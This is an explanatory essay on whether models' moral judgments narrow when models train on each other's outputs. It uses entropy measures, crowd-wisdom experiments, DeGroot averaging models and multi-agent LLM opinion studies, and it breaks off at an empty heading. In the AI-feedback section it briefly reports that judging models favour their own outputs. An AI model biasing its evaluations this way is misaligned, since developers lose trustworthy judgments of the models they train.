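# Value homogenization when language models learn from each other's judgments

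## How models learn from each other's judgments, and how to tell whether their values narrow

Developers train language models on large amounts of text, first to predict the next word and then to give answers that people find useful and acceptable. People ask these models for advice, much of which is moral even if nobody labels it so. Value homogenization is a fall in the variety of moral judgments that models give. It can happen within one model, which comes to answer a question the same way every time, or across models that used to differ and now agree.

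Models increasingly learn from other models. A developer may train a new model on text that an older one wrote, or on the older one's ratings of possible answers, and the new model's output may then help train a third. This is called a model-to-model loop. Whether these loops narrow moral judgment is partly an empirical question and partly a mathematical one, and the answer depends on what passes between the models and on what one measures.

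Suppose Dana's friend missed a shift after a relapse into heavy drinking and told the manager it was flu. The manager phones Dana to check, and the friend will lose the job if Dana tells the truth. When asked whether Dana should lie, some people put loyalty first, others put honesty first, and quite a few would want to know what the job is. If an older model answers that Dana should lie, its answer can reach other models through training text, distillation, AI feedback, or messages that models exchange while they work.

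### Four routes from one model to another

The most direct way for one model's judgments to reach another is through training text. For example, someone pastes an older model's answer into an advice page, and a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) collects it for the next model's training data. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages and corrected for false positives and false negatives. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, and that this share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. Among English-only pages, the share was 32.8%. These figures measure what a crawler could collect. Developers filter and weight web data before training, so the machine-written share of any one model's training data could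 be much higher or lower.

Developers also produce such text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic data a standard component of training. Developers often have a model rephrase web pages as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. The builders of one public collection, Nemotron-CC, rephrased two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) this way. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, puts the synthetic part of their pre-training text at about 10 trillion tokens. For another open model, Trinity Large, a data company generated over 8 trillion tokens towards a mix of 20 trillion, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

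These totals overstate how much moral judgment passes between models this way. Much of K2-Horizon's synthetic text is worked mathematics and programming, and a model that rephrases a human author's page is supposed to keep the author's content. Because synthetic data at this scale easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns, the K2 Team randomly recombined attributes of their prompts to get tens of billions of distinct ones. This varies the topic and form of the text, but a billion differently worded prompts could still produce the same verdict on Dana.

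Model judgment also affects which human writing enters training data. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that scores web pages for educational quality, relies on ratings from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Niklaus and colleagues and the K2 Team both used its scores to sort their web text. An essay on loyalty that scores badly may never be used to train the next model.

Distillation is more direct. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists among distillation's uses transferring a large model's abilities to a small one and merging several specialist models. The student can learn from the teacher's finished text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. In Dana's case, suppose the teacher answers yes 60% of the time. A student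 that learns to match the probabilities will also answer yes about 60% of the time, whereas a student that sees only the teacher's most likely answer to each question will learn to say yes every time.

Even probability matching can lose the minority answer if the student cannot copy the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng construct an example in which the teacher's distribution has two equal peaks and the student can form only one. The result depends on which direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the gap between two distributions, is minimized in training. The forward direction penalizes the student for neglecting what the teacher rates as likely, so the student's single peak stretches across both of the teacher's. The reverse direction penalizes the student for producing what the teacher rates as unlikely, so the student settles near one peak and drops the other.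 Developers choose a training objective for reasons of quality and cost, but their choice can also determine whether a minority view survives.

Distillation looks routine inside companies. Song and Zheng describe growing use of on-policy distillation, where the teacher corrects the student's own attempts, and the K2 Team finished their smallest model with a version that uses several teachers. Evidence of distillation between companies comes mainly from accusers. In September 2026, CyberScoop reported that three US security agencies alleged that distilling American models forms "the core" of the strategy of Chinese developers including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. China rejected the charge, according to the Associated Press (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had earlier counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare.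 These complaints concern capabilities. Moral leanings may also transfer, but a count of exchanges cannot establish that.

In AI feedback, a judging model picks the better of two answers, and the developer trains a model towards answers like it. For example, the judge might compare two draft replies to Dana, one in favor of lying and one against it. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes an early version, Constitutional AI, in which a model was given a written list of principles and its preferences replaced human labels of harmlessness. The paper also cites findings that judging models are biased towards their own outputs, which is a reason to monitor AI feedback closely.

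Models already learn from each other's judgments. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to produce training conversations and rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train future versions of Claude. In this case, the models all come from one company and the process is based on a document written by humans. It is harder to tell how far other developers have gone. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still depend heavily on human feedback and that there is little transparency about the process.

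Models also influence each other during use. For example, one model may draft a reply and revise it after another criticizes it, or a system may ask five models the same question and return the most common answer. Neither process changes the models themselves, so the influence ends with the conversation unless someone later trains a model on the transcript.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) examines 7,244 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and finds that 563 of them (7.8%) started a subagent, a further model instance that takes over part of the job. The rate varies widely with product and task. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports subagents in 96.5% and 98.9% of trials for two Claude models answering questions about large code repositories, against 1.1% and 0.3% for two Gemini models that also had a delegation tool. These figures all describe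 delegation of technical work, such as searching files, which is very different from asking for a second opinion on whether Dana should lie.

### Three harms that need not come together

Suppose six of ten models favor lying and four oppose it, and after they learn from each other's judgments, nine are on the same side. Someone who consults several of the models will now rarely encounter the case for the other answer. Diversity has fallen even if the nine oppose lying, which was originally the minority view.

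An early error can also become permanent. The resulting state, called lock-in, is one in which a view dominates and new evidence or argument no longer shifts it. Suppose nine models in ten say Dana should lie, because early answers assumed that the friend works at a desk. Dana then adds that the friend drives a school bus. If the models still recommend the lie, and their answers train successors that do the same, the error has locked in, even though the split is still nine to one and diversity has not fallen. Models can also agree completely without lock-in, as when all ten give the same answer but change it on learning about the bus.

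Majority amplification means that the majority view has a larger share after the loop than before it. If the majority grows from six models in ten to seven, but every model is still open to argument, that is amplification without lock-in. When only two answers are possible, a growing majority always reduces variety, but with three it may not. For example, 60 of 100 replies might favour lying and 40 telling the truth at first, while after some rounds 64 favour lying, 18 favour the truth and 18 say Dana should refuse to discuss the matter. The majority has grown, but the replies now include three views instead of two.

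A loop that amplifies the majority view among models could be amplifying a minority view among humans. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that next-word prediction favours common continuations over rare ones, and that the resulting drift is towards the norms of English-speaking, wealthier populations, mostly in the Global North, rather than towards any neutral centre. Those groups dominate the training text but are a minority of the world's people.

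### Counting disagreement

Two simple numbers describe how spread out a set of answers is. Entropy, measured in bits, is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers that give verdict k. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 for an even split between two verdicts. For ten models split 6 to 4, the "yes" share contributes 0.6 × 0.737 and the "no" share 0.4 × 1.322, which comes to 0.97 bits. A 9 to 1 split gives 0.47 bits.

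Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ:

D = 1 − Σ pₖ²

The chance that two randomly drawn answers differ is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48 for the 6 to 4 split and 0.18 for the 9 to 1 split. Both figures assume drawing with replacement, so the same answer can be drawn twice. If the two answers must come from different models, the chances are 0.53 and 0.20. In the example with a third verdict, entropy rises from 0.97 to 1.30 bits and disagreement from 0.48 to 0.53, even though the majority grows.

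Both numbers are the same for a 6 to 4 split in favor of lying and a 6 to 4 split against it, so anyone studying majority amplification has to track the share held by the verdict that started as the majority. No measure of spread can detect lock-in. Testing for it requires giving the models a new fact or argument and checking whether their answers change.

Pooling answers from several models can also hide whether the models differ from each other. Suppose one group has six models that always say yes to a question and four that always say no, while another has ten models that each say yes 60% of the time. If every model answers many times, the pooled answers are about 60% yes in both groups. Telling the groups apart requires separating within-model diversity, which is how much one model's answers to a question vary when it is asked repeatedly, from between-model diversity, which is how much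 the models differ from each other. Pooled entropy is exactly the sum of the average entropy within the models and a remainder that measures how much a model's identity reveals about its answer.

| Ten models | Pooled entropy (bits) | Average within models | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six always say yes, four always say no | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Each says yes 60% of the time | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
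| Nine always say yes, one always says no | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

If the models are split into fixed camps, each one gives Dana the same verdict every time, and Dana can get the other view only by switching models. If every model's verdicts vary in the same proportions, switching doesn't help, but asking again might. A loop could turn either arrangement into the other without changing the pooled figures, so the change would not show up in a study that reported only those figures.

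Test settings can also hide the distinction. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and at temperature 0 the model picks the most likely word each time. If the ten wavering models must answer Dana's question in one word at temperature 0, all ten say yes, while the fixed camps still split 6 to 4.

This limits what we can conclude from *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, including 484 from a forum about friendship, and used GPT-4o to help identify the values behind two options for each. They then asked three separately developed models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash, to choose between the options. Across forums, all three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection, the category where Dana's loyalty would roughly fall.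 But the models ran at temperature 0, so we can't tell whether each would always choose that way or would do so only 55% of the time. The study also tested the models at only one point in time, so it can't show that they used to differ more, let alone that a loop made them alike.

Within-model diversity is not always good, either. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the two options, about 92.5% of choices stayed the same. The rest changed with the order, so they were noise rather than evidence of a second moral view, but an entropy calculation would still count them as diversity.

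### When agreement is no loss

Models should all agree that slavery is wrong. The entropy of their answers to that question should be zero, and reintroducing disagreement would make the models worse. A fall in diversity is a loss when the view that disappeared was worth considering, and we can't tell whether it was from a measure of diversity alone.

A judgment that models copied can still be well supported. Models agree about slavery largely because they copied human writing that condemns it, and the people who wrote it had good reasons, including the testimony of those who had been enslaved. But when models copy a judgment from one another, the number that agree adds no evidence that it is right. Suppose, for illustration, that a question has a right answer and each model finds it 60% of the time. If ten models judge independently and all agree, then starting from even odds, the odds that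 they are right are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are 1.5 to 1, the same as for one model alone.

Real models are not independent, even when no loop connects them. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, compared the published training sources of well-known models and found substantial overlap in the web crawls, encyclopedia articles and book collections they used. Newer models can share synthetic sources too. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of one 2026 model's pre-training text comes from Nvidia's public Nemotron collection. Four of the K2-Horizon models share a single 22-trillion-token corpus. When two such models agree about Dana, their shared training data may be why.

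Three tests would help distinguish warranted agreement from agreement produced by copying. The first is to change the details of the case. A judgment based on reasons should change if the friend turns out to drive a school bus, but not if the answer options are reordered. The second is to ask or train the models without access to each other's answers and see whether they still agree. The third is to run the same loop from the opposite starting point, with six models against lying and four for it. If the initial majority wins both times, the loop amplifies whichever view starts out more common. If the same verdict wins both times, something other than the initial majority is determining the result, which might be a better argument or a bias that all the models share. Distinguishing between those two requires evidence from outside the loop, such as fresh judgments from people who have heard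 both sides.

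## Human crowds that see one another's estimates

Researchers studied how people copy each other's judgments long before they studied the same behavior in language models. Most experiments use factual questions, such as how many pennies are in a photograph, so that experimenters can check whether a group that comes to agree has also moved closer to the truth.

### Why averaging works, and when it fails

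The wisdom of crowds is the finding that the average of many people's estimates is often more accurate than most of the individual estimates. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* recounts the classic case, in which Francis Galton took 784 farmers' guesses at the weight of an ox and found that the median, or middle guess, was more accurate than the individual guesses.

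This works because some people guess too high and others too low. If they err independently, and are no more likely to err in one direction than the other, the expected squared error of the average is σ²/n, where σ² is the expected squared error of a single guess and n is the number of people. If their errors are correlated, it is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. At ρ = 0.3, a hundred people are worth about as much as three independent ones, and adding a million more hardly helps. An error that everyone makes, perhaps because the photograph hides the bottom layer of pennies, doesn't shrink at all.

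Copying has a more complicated effect. The diversity prediction theorem is an identity that holds for any set of guesses:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Here the collective error is the squared distance between the crowd's average and the truth, the individual error is the squared distance between one person's guess and the truth, and diversity is the variance of the guesses. Reducing diversity does not necessarily hurt the crowd, because copying also changes the individual errors. Suppose a jar holds 100 candies and three people guess 70, 90 and 110. Each person then moves their guess halfway towards the group's average, and later does so again.

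| | Guesses | Collective error | Average individual error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70, 90, 110 | 100 | 367 | 267 |
| After one revision | 80, 90, 100 | 100 | 167 | 67 |
| After two | 85, 90, 95 | 100 | 117 | 17 |

The individual guesses improve, but the crowd's average stays at 90, so its accuracy doesn't change. After the second revision, everyone's guess is below 100. Someone who asks all three people will hear numbers between 85 and 95 and may rule out the right answer.

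### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found much the same pattern in real groups. They put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question in each of five rounds. On two questions the students saw nobody else's answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw every member's answers from all earlier rounds. The students sat in separate cubicles and could not talk. The experimenters paid only for accuracy, so students earned nothing extra just for agreeing.

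Diversity fell sharply when students could see other answers and hardly changed when they couldn't. The collective error fell only slightly, without clear statistical evidence of improvement, and even that drop may be due more to how the crowd was scored than to learning. A few students guessed enormous numbers, which inflated the plain average. The true count of murders was 198, but the plain average of the first guesses was 838, while the geometric mean, which limits the effect of very large guesses, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues scored each crowd by its geometric mean, which tended to be too low, but showed students the plain average, which was far too high. Students who moved towards the average they saw therefore raised the crowd's score, bringing it closer to the truth.

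The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's guesses. Counting outward from the middle of the ranked guesses, an observer had to include about one more person on each side to enclose the correct answer than in the groups without social information. Students who had seen other answers also grew more confident in their own than students who had not.

Part of that confidence was justified. If diversity falls while the collective error stays the same, the theorem implies that the average individual error has fallen. Becker (2018) notes in the dissertation *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that Farrell's reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. A typical student would have been right to think their own answer had improved, but an outsider should not have taken the students' agreement as a sign that the group had found the answer.

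Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in an article with the same title as the dissertation, ran a larger experiment and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Most of the participants belonged to networks of 40 and revised their answers twice, each time after seeing their neighbors' average answer. In the decentralized networks, everyone had four neighbors. In the centralized ones, one randomly chosen person was the only neighbor of the other 39, who therefore saw only that person's answer.

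In the decentralized networks, the spread of answers fell by 43% over two revisions, but individual error also fell by 23% and the error of the group's average by 10%. Control groups, whose members revised their answers alone, showed no significant change in the accuracy of the average.

The crowd in the candy example couldn't improve because all three people moved by the same fraction. In the experiment, people whose first answers were accurate moved less, even after Becker and colleagues allowed for how far each person's first answer was from their neighbors' answers. The average therefore drifted towards the accurate people's estimates. Across 59 group tasks, the average improved more when the link between accuracy and moving less was stronger.

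The centralized networks lost almost the same amount of diversity, 42%, but their averages moved towards the central person's first guess. When that guess pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the average fell by 43%, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%. Choosing a good guesser for the center would not have solved this, because accuracy on one type of question barely predicted accuracy on another. A developer who trains many models on one judging model's ratings creates a similar arrangement, and could not tell from the loss of diversity whether the judge was making the other models' answers better or worse.

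Becker argues from simulations that the Zurich crowds showed no improvement because the groups were too small for the experiment to detect the effect. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) give a different explanation in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, based on a reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 participants, including these two. They find that the best network depends on the first guesses. When a few guesses are absurdly high, they dominate the plain average, and a group often does better if one random member has extra influence, since that member is unlikely to have made one of those guesses. When the first guesses are closer to a symmetric bell curve, equal influence works better.

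This seems right for estimates of murders and calories. But a moral rating between 0 and 1 can't be a thousand times too high, so a group rating an act has much less reason to want a dominant member.

### Early luck

In all these experiments, people gave a first answer alone. A model that learns from web text is more like a shopper reading reviews, because it is exposed to others' judgments before it forms its own. In that case, the order in which judgments appear can matter a great deal.

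Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers split the rest into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

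Popular songs took a larger share of the downloads in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently. Which songs became popular also varied more between worlds than between separate samples of independent listeners. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

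A visitor to one world would have seen people converge on a set of hits and might reasonably have thought that those songs were better. Only a comparison between worlds could show how much of their success was luck. The comparison also shows that copying can make people more alike within each group while the groups grow apart. If several developers each trained new models on their own older models' answers, the models in each family might likewise become more alike while the families grew apart. Researchers who studied one family would then find homogenization, but they might find the opposite if they compared families.

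*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) went further by inverting the popularity ranking, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded, and then letting 12,207 people choose. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. An early error can therefore sustain itself for a while, even if people's actual preferences continue to work against it.

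### Repeated averaging

The DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, treats an exchange of opinions as repeated averaging. Each agent holds an opinion, written as a number, and replaces it in every round with a weighted average of the opinions it sees:

x(t+1) = W x(t)

Here x(t) is the list of opinions in round t, and W is a table of weights. Row i lists the weight agent i gives to each opinion, and each row sums to 1.

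Suppose three judges rate how acceptable it is for Dana to lie to the manager, from 0 for completely wrong to 1 for completely fine. Judge A says 0.9, B says 0.2 and C says 0.4. A gives a weight of 0.8 to A's own rating and 0.1 to each of the others. B and C each give 0.5 to their own rating and 0.5 to A's. After one round, A's rating is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.78.

| Round | A | B | C |
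|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Limit | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The final opinion is a weighted average of the first ones, and the weights measure each judge's influence. The weights are the row of numbers s that sums to 1 and satisfies s = sW. For B this means s_B = 0.1 s_A + 0.5 s_B, so B has a fifth of A's influence, as does C. The influences are therefore 0.714, 0.143 and 0.143, and the consensus is 0.714 × 0.9 + 0.143 × 0.2 + 0.143 × 0.4, or about 0.73. The plain mean of the first ratings is 0.5. Two of the three judges started below the midpoint, but in this case all three ended up with the same opinion, well above it.

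Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, set out when such a process ends in agreement. Two conditions are enough. There must be a chain of attention from every agent to every other, because two groups that ignore each other can settle on different views. And the agents must not be stuck in a rhythm, as when two people each adopt the other's opinion and swap views forever. If everyone is connected, a single agent who gives some weight to their own current opinion prevents this. The speed depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of W in absolute value, which is 0.5 for the three judges, so their remaining disagreement roughly halves each round. (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that this predicts how fast language models agree but not what they agree on.)

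In this model, people reach agreement more easily than they reach the truth. Golub and Jackson assume that everyone starts with an independent, unbiased but noisy estimate. They prove that a growing crowd converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero, regardless of how quickly the crowd agrees. A small group prevents this if it keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention, directly or through others, as the crowd grows.

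One of the two networks in the experiment by Becker and colleagues meets this condition and the other does not. When attention is mutual and people weight their neighbors equally, a person's influence is proportional to their number of neighbors, provided that everyone gives the same weight to their own last answer. In the decentralized network, each of the 40 people then has 1/40 of the influence. In the centralized network, the central person has half, and would still have half in a network of a million people. If the 40 people in the centralized network kept averaging until they agreed, their estimate would be about as reliable as that of four independent people.

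Stubborn people also have more influence. Under the same rules, someone who keeps 80% of their own opinion each round has two and a half times the influence of an equally connected person who keeps 50%. In the decentralized crowds, the people who held on to their answers tended to be the accurate ones, so their greater influence could make the crowd's average more accurate than it was at first.

Equal influence does not reduce a bias that everybody shares. Influences sum to 1, so if all three judges start 0.2 too high, the consensus will be 0.2 too high however influence is divided among them.

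People do not keep averaging forever, either. Becker and colleagues looked at the revisions that fit the model, meaning those that landed somewhere between a person's own answer and the neighbors' average. In the first revision 19% of these left the answer unchanged, and in the second 35% did. The Friedkin–Johnsen model allows for some of this reluctance by giving each agent a permanent pull towards its first opinion:

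x(t+1) = λ W x(t) + (1 − λ) x(0)

When λ is 1, this is the DeGroot model. When λ is 0.5, the three judges settle at 0.83, 0.41 and 0.54, so B still thinks that Dana should not lie. Giving lasting weight to one's own first judgment preserves mistakes as well as diversity.

Neither model can represent a new argument. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) point out in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* that every opinion in both models stays within the range of the first opinions. Their groups of language models sometimes moved outside that range. If three real judges learned that Dana's friend drives a school bus, they might all drop to 0.1, which averaging 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 cannot produce.

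### When there is no answer key

Much of this applies unchanged to moral judgment. Diversity, confidence and influence can all be measured without knowing the right answer, and the DeGroot equation works the same way whether x is a number of candies or the acceptability of a lie. People or models who see each other's moral ratings will probably become more alike, and the result will probably depend on whom they listen to. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that herding is even stronger for attitudes with no correct answer, but they tested only factual questions, because studies of attitudes can't show whether influence helps or harms.

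The encouraging part of the evidence is the hardest to apply to moral questions. Becker and colleagues' crowds improved because accurate people revised their estimates less. On a moral question, the people who refuse to change their answers may have the best reasons, or they may have grown up in a community where nobody questioned the view. Without an answer key, no one can calculate whether people who hold firm are more accurate.

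Moral questions also often require a yes-or-no answer instead of a number, since Dana either lies or doesn't. Becker reviews simple models in which agents hold one of two opinions and adopt that of a random neighbor or of most of their neighbors. The consensus in these models usually matches the initial majority. Becker also cites evidence that on yes-or-no questions, confident people are more accurate only when the majority is already right. Social influence might therefore correct errors in numerical estimates but amplify errors in yes-or-no answers, although Becker found no experiment that tested this with a simple exchange of answers. If so, experiments on estimating candies and calories understate the risk of copying answers to yes-or-no moral questions.

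The value of independence depends on whether one thinks moral questions have right answers. If they do, independent judges can still share an error. A thousand people questioned separately in a slaveholding society might mostly have defended slavery, because they had learned their morals from the same sources, and averaging their answers would not have helped. If there are no right answers, a consensus of 0.73 is no more or less accurate than a mean of 0.5, but one could still fairly ask why judge A should have five times as much influence as judge B.

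The music experiment suggests a partial way to work without an answer key. Its 48 songs had no correct ranking either, so Salganik and colleagues compared people who saw others' choices with people who chose alone, and compared the eight worlds with each other. A researcher could likewise compare models' separate answers about Dana with the results of many runs of one loop from the same starting point. If the runs end in different verdicts, the verdict in any one of them is largely due to chance.

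The separate answers are a useful baseline, but not necessarily better. People in these experiments saw only numbers or download counts, while people who discuss a moral question can also give each other reasons. Becker describes a study by Navajas and colleagues in which small groups that talked produced better factual estimates than large crowds of independent people, and participants reported that giving explicit arguments was an important part of the discussion. If one judge persuades the other two by pointing out something they had missed, their ratings will converge as they do in the table, but the judges will have a much better reason to agree.

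## Networks of language models compared with averaging models

The DeGroot model predicts how fast a connected group will agree and what it will agree on. Yazici and colleagues tested both predictions on language models that exchanged written messages.

### Agreement on an unexpected opinion

Each experiment used 20 agents, all copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive Google model. The researchers prompted each agent to play someone who loved, hated or felt neutral about a topic. The eight topics included euthanasia, veganism, gene editing and Bitcoin. In most experiments the researchers linked agents at random, and in a few they arranged them in a ring or linked every agent to every other. For 80 rounds, each agent read its own last message and those of its neighbors and then wrote a new one.

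A separate model, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, gave each message a whole-number score from −3 (against) to 3 (for), and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.41 for an even mix of 0, 0.5 and 1. In 50 experiments on Bitcoin, the standard deviation started at about 0.4 and fell exponentially to about 0.1. Across the 315 main experiments, the final standard deviation averaged 0.083, which is half a step on the seven-point scale.

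In the DeGroot model, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, λ₂, gives the number of rounds in which disagreement halves:

t½ = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

Suppose each of 20 agents gives 60% of the weight to its own opinion and divides the rest equally among its neighbors. If every agent sees all the others, λ₂ is 0.58 and disagreement halves in about 1.3 rounds. In a ring where each agent sees only the two beside it, λ₂ is 0.98 and halving takes about 35 rounds. Yazici and colleagues measured halving times that closely followed this relationship with λ₂.

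The match is less surprising given that the researchers instructed "open-minded" agents in the prompts to give their own previous opinion a weight of 0.60, and "self-confident" agents to give theirs 0.80. When the researchers removed these numbers, the final spread doubled to 0.165. The experiment therefore partly measured how well Gemini follows an instruction to average.

The forecast of the final opinion failed, with a root mean square error of 0.32 on the 0-to-1 scale. It was right about the category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, which is no better than guessing. To find out what decided the outcome instead, Yazici and colleagues ran 150 experiments on Bitcoin and veganism in which a large majority started on one side. Groups that started against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favor could turn against it. On veganism, groups drifted towards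 approval. A starting majority could therefore lose, the opposite of majority amplification. The researchers suggest that these leanings come from Gemini's training. They did not run this test on euthanasia, the most plainly moral of their topics.

### Opinions outside the starting range

Opinions in the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models never leave the starting range, because every update is a weighted average of numbers already inside it, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The set of points that such averaging can reach is called the convex hull of the starting points. When an opinion is a single number, the hull is the interval from the lowest starting opinion to the highest. An opinion outside that interval therefore shows that averaging alone did not produce it.

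Pokharel and Dantu studied 90 deliberations about medical diagnosis, looking for cases where the models' beliefs moved outside their starting range, which averaging can't produce. Three copies of a model read a list of symptoms, gave probabilities to the five diseases they considered most likely out of 42, and revised them over five rounds. Each copy saw one other copy's answer and explanation. In one run, the probability of Covid, the correct diagnosis, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, although all three copies had started with nearly the same beliefs.

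The number of escapes depends on how far outside the starting range a probability must move to count as one. The probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the starting range in 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, 27% with gpt-oss-20b and 23% with Qwen3-32B. With a threshold of 0.02, the share of runs was about 75% for all three models.

Pokharel and Dantu explain the escapes by a hidden anchor, a fixed belief b that keeps pulling on an agent whatever its neighbor writes:

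x(t+1) = x(t) + α (neighbor's opinion − x(t)) + β (b − x(t))

They fitted this equation to some runs and used it to predict others. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation in how opinions changed, against about 5% for the averaging models. For Qwen, it did no better than the averaging models, and for gpt-oss it did worse than predicting the average change every time. The evidence for an anchor is therefore good only for Llama, and even there the anchor is inferred from the answers, since nobody has located it inside the model. The escapes did not make Llama more accurate. Its groups reached the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

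A model may also change its answer just because someone asks again. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested this with eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters. Dhayalkar wrote a preset confidence in a claim into the chat history, as if the model had already stated it, then showed the model another participant's number and asked for an updated answer. Between 22% and 68% of the new answers, depending on the model, escaped the range between the two numbers. Dhayalkar then asked the models to reconsider without showing them another number. With the drift in these answers as the baseline, only 4% to 38% of answers counted as escapes. Pokharel and Dantu had no such control, so some of the escapes they found may have had little to do with deliberation.

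### A resting point for each topic

A partner's influence is easier to separate from the model's own leanings when only two agents are in a conversation. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of copies of the same model discuss twelve statements for five rounds. They used six models and every combination of starting opinions on a five-point scale. After each round, they asked both agents to rate the statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), then removed the question from the agents' memory so it could not affect the conversation.

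The pairs' opinions usually moved towards an attractor, a resting point that depended on the topic and the model. Most of the movement happened in the first round, and agents that started further from the attractor moved more. The attractor was often close to the rating that the model gave when it wasn't assigned a role. In all six models, the pull towards the attractor explained more of the opinion change than any other factor, including the partner's opinion.

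Two of the statements were moral. The table shows the estimated attractors for the four open models. The other two models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4.1-fast, moved too little on abortion for the researchers to estimate these models' attractors with any precision.

| Model | "Abortions should be legal" | "You can only be a moral person if you believe in God" |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.93 | −0.73 |
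| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.66 | −1.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.19 | −1.57 |
| DolphinMixtral | −0.27 | −0.58 |

DolphinMixtral is a version of Mixtral that its developers retrained to undo its alignment, the training that steers a model towards acceptable answers. Its attractor on abortion is slight opposition, whereas Mixtral's is strong support. A group of DolphinMixtral models and a group of Mixtral models could each become uniform and still disagree with each other, so agreement within a group is weak evidence that models in general are becoming alike.

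An agent may seem to hold an opinion when it only tends to agree with statements, whatever they claim. To detect this, Brockers and colleagues also used a negated version of every statement. An agent that rates "Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky" at 1 should rate the claim that he is not greater at about −1. Llama tended to agree with both a statement and its negation, while Qwen leaned slightly towards disagreeing with both. GPT-4o-mini and Grok showed almost no such bias.

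Grok was also the exception to convergence, as the distance between its two agents stayed mostly constant. Grok and GPT-4o-mini changed their opinions least overall. The partner's opinion mattered more for them relative to the topic's attractor, but mainly because the attractor had so little effect on them. Their partners did not move them much either. So conversation between copies of a model does not always make them agree, although five rounds is a short test.

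Larger networks show a similar pull. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated discussions among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and compared several equations for how opinions change. One of them extends the Friedkin–Johnsen model with a constant pull towards an opinion b:

x(t+1) = p W x(t) + q x(0) + r b

Here p, q and r sum to 1. The value of b depends on the model and the topic but not on the agents' starting opinions. Adding such a term reduced the accumulated error in predicting the group's mean opinion by up to 88%.

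### Misreadings that accumulate

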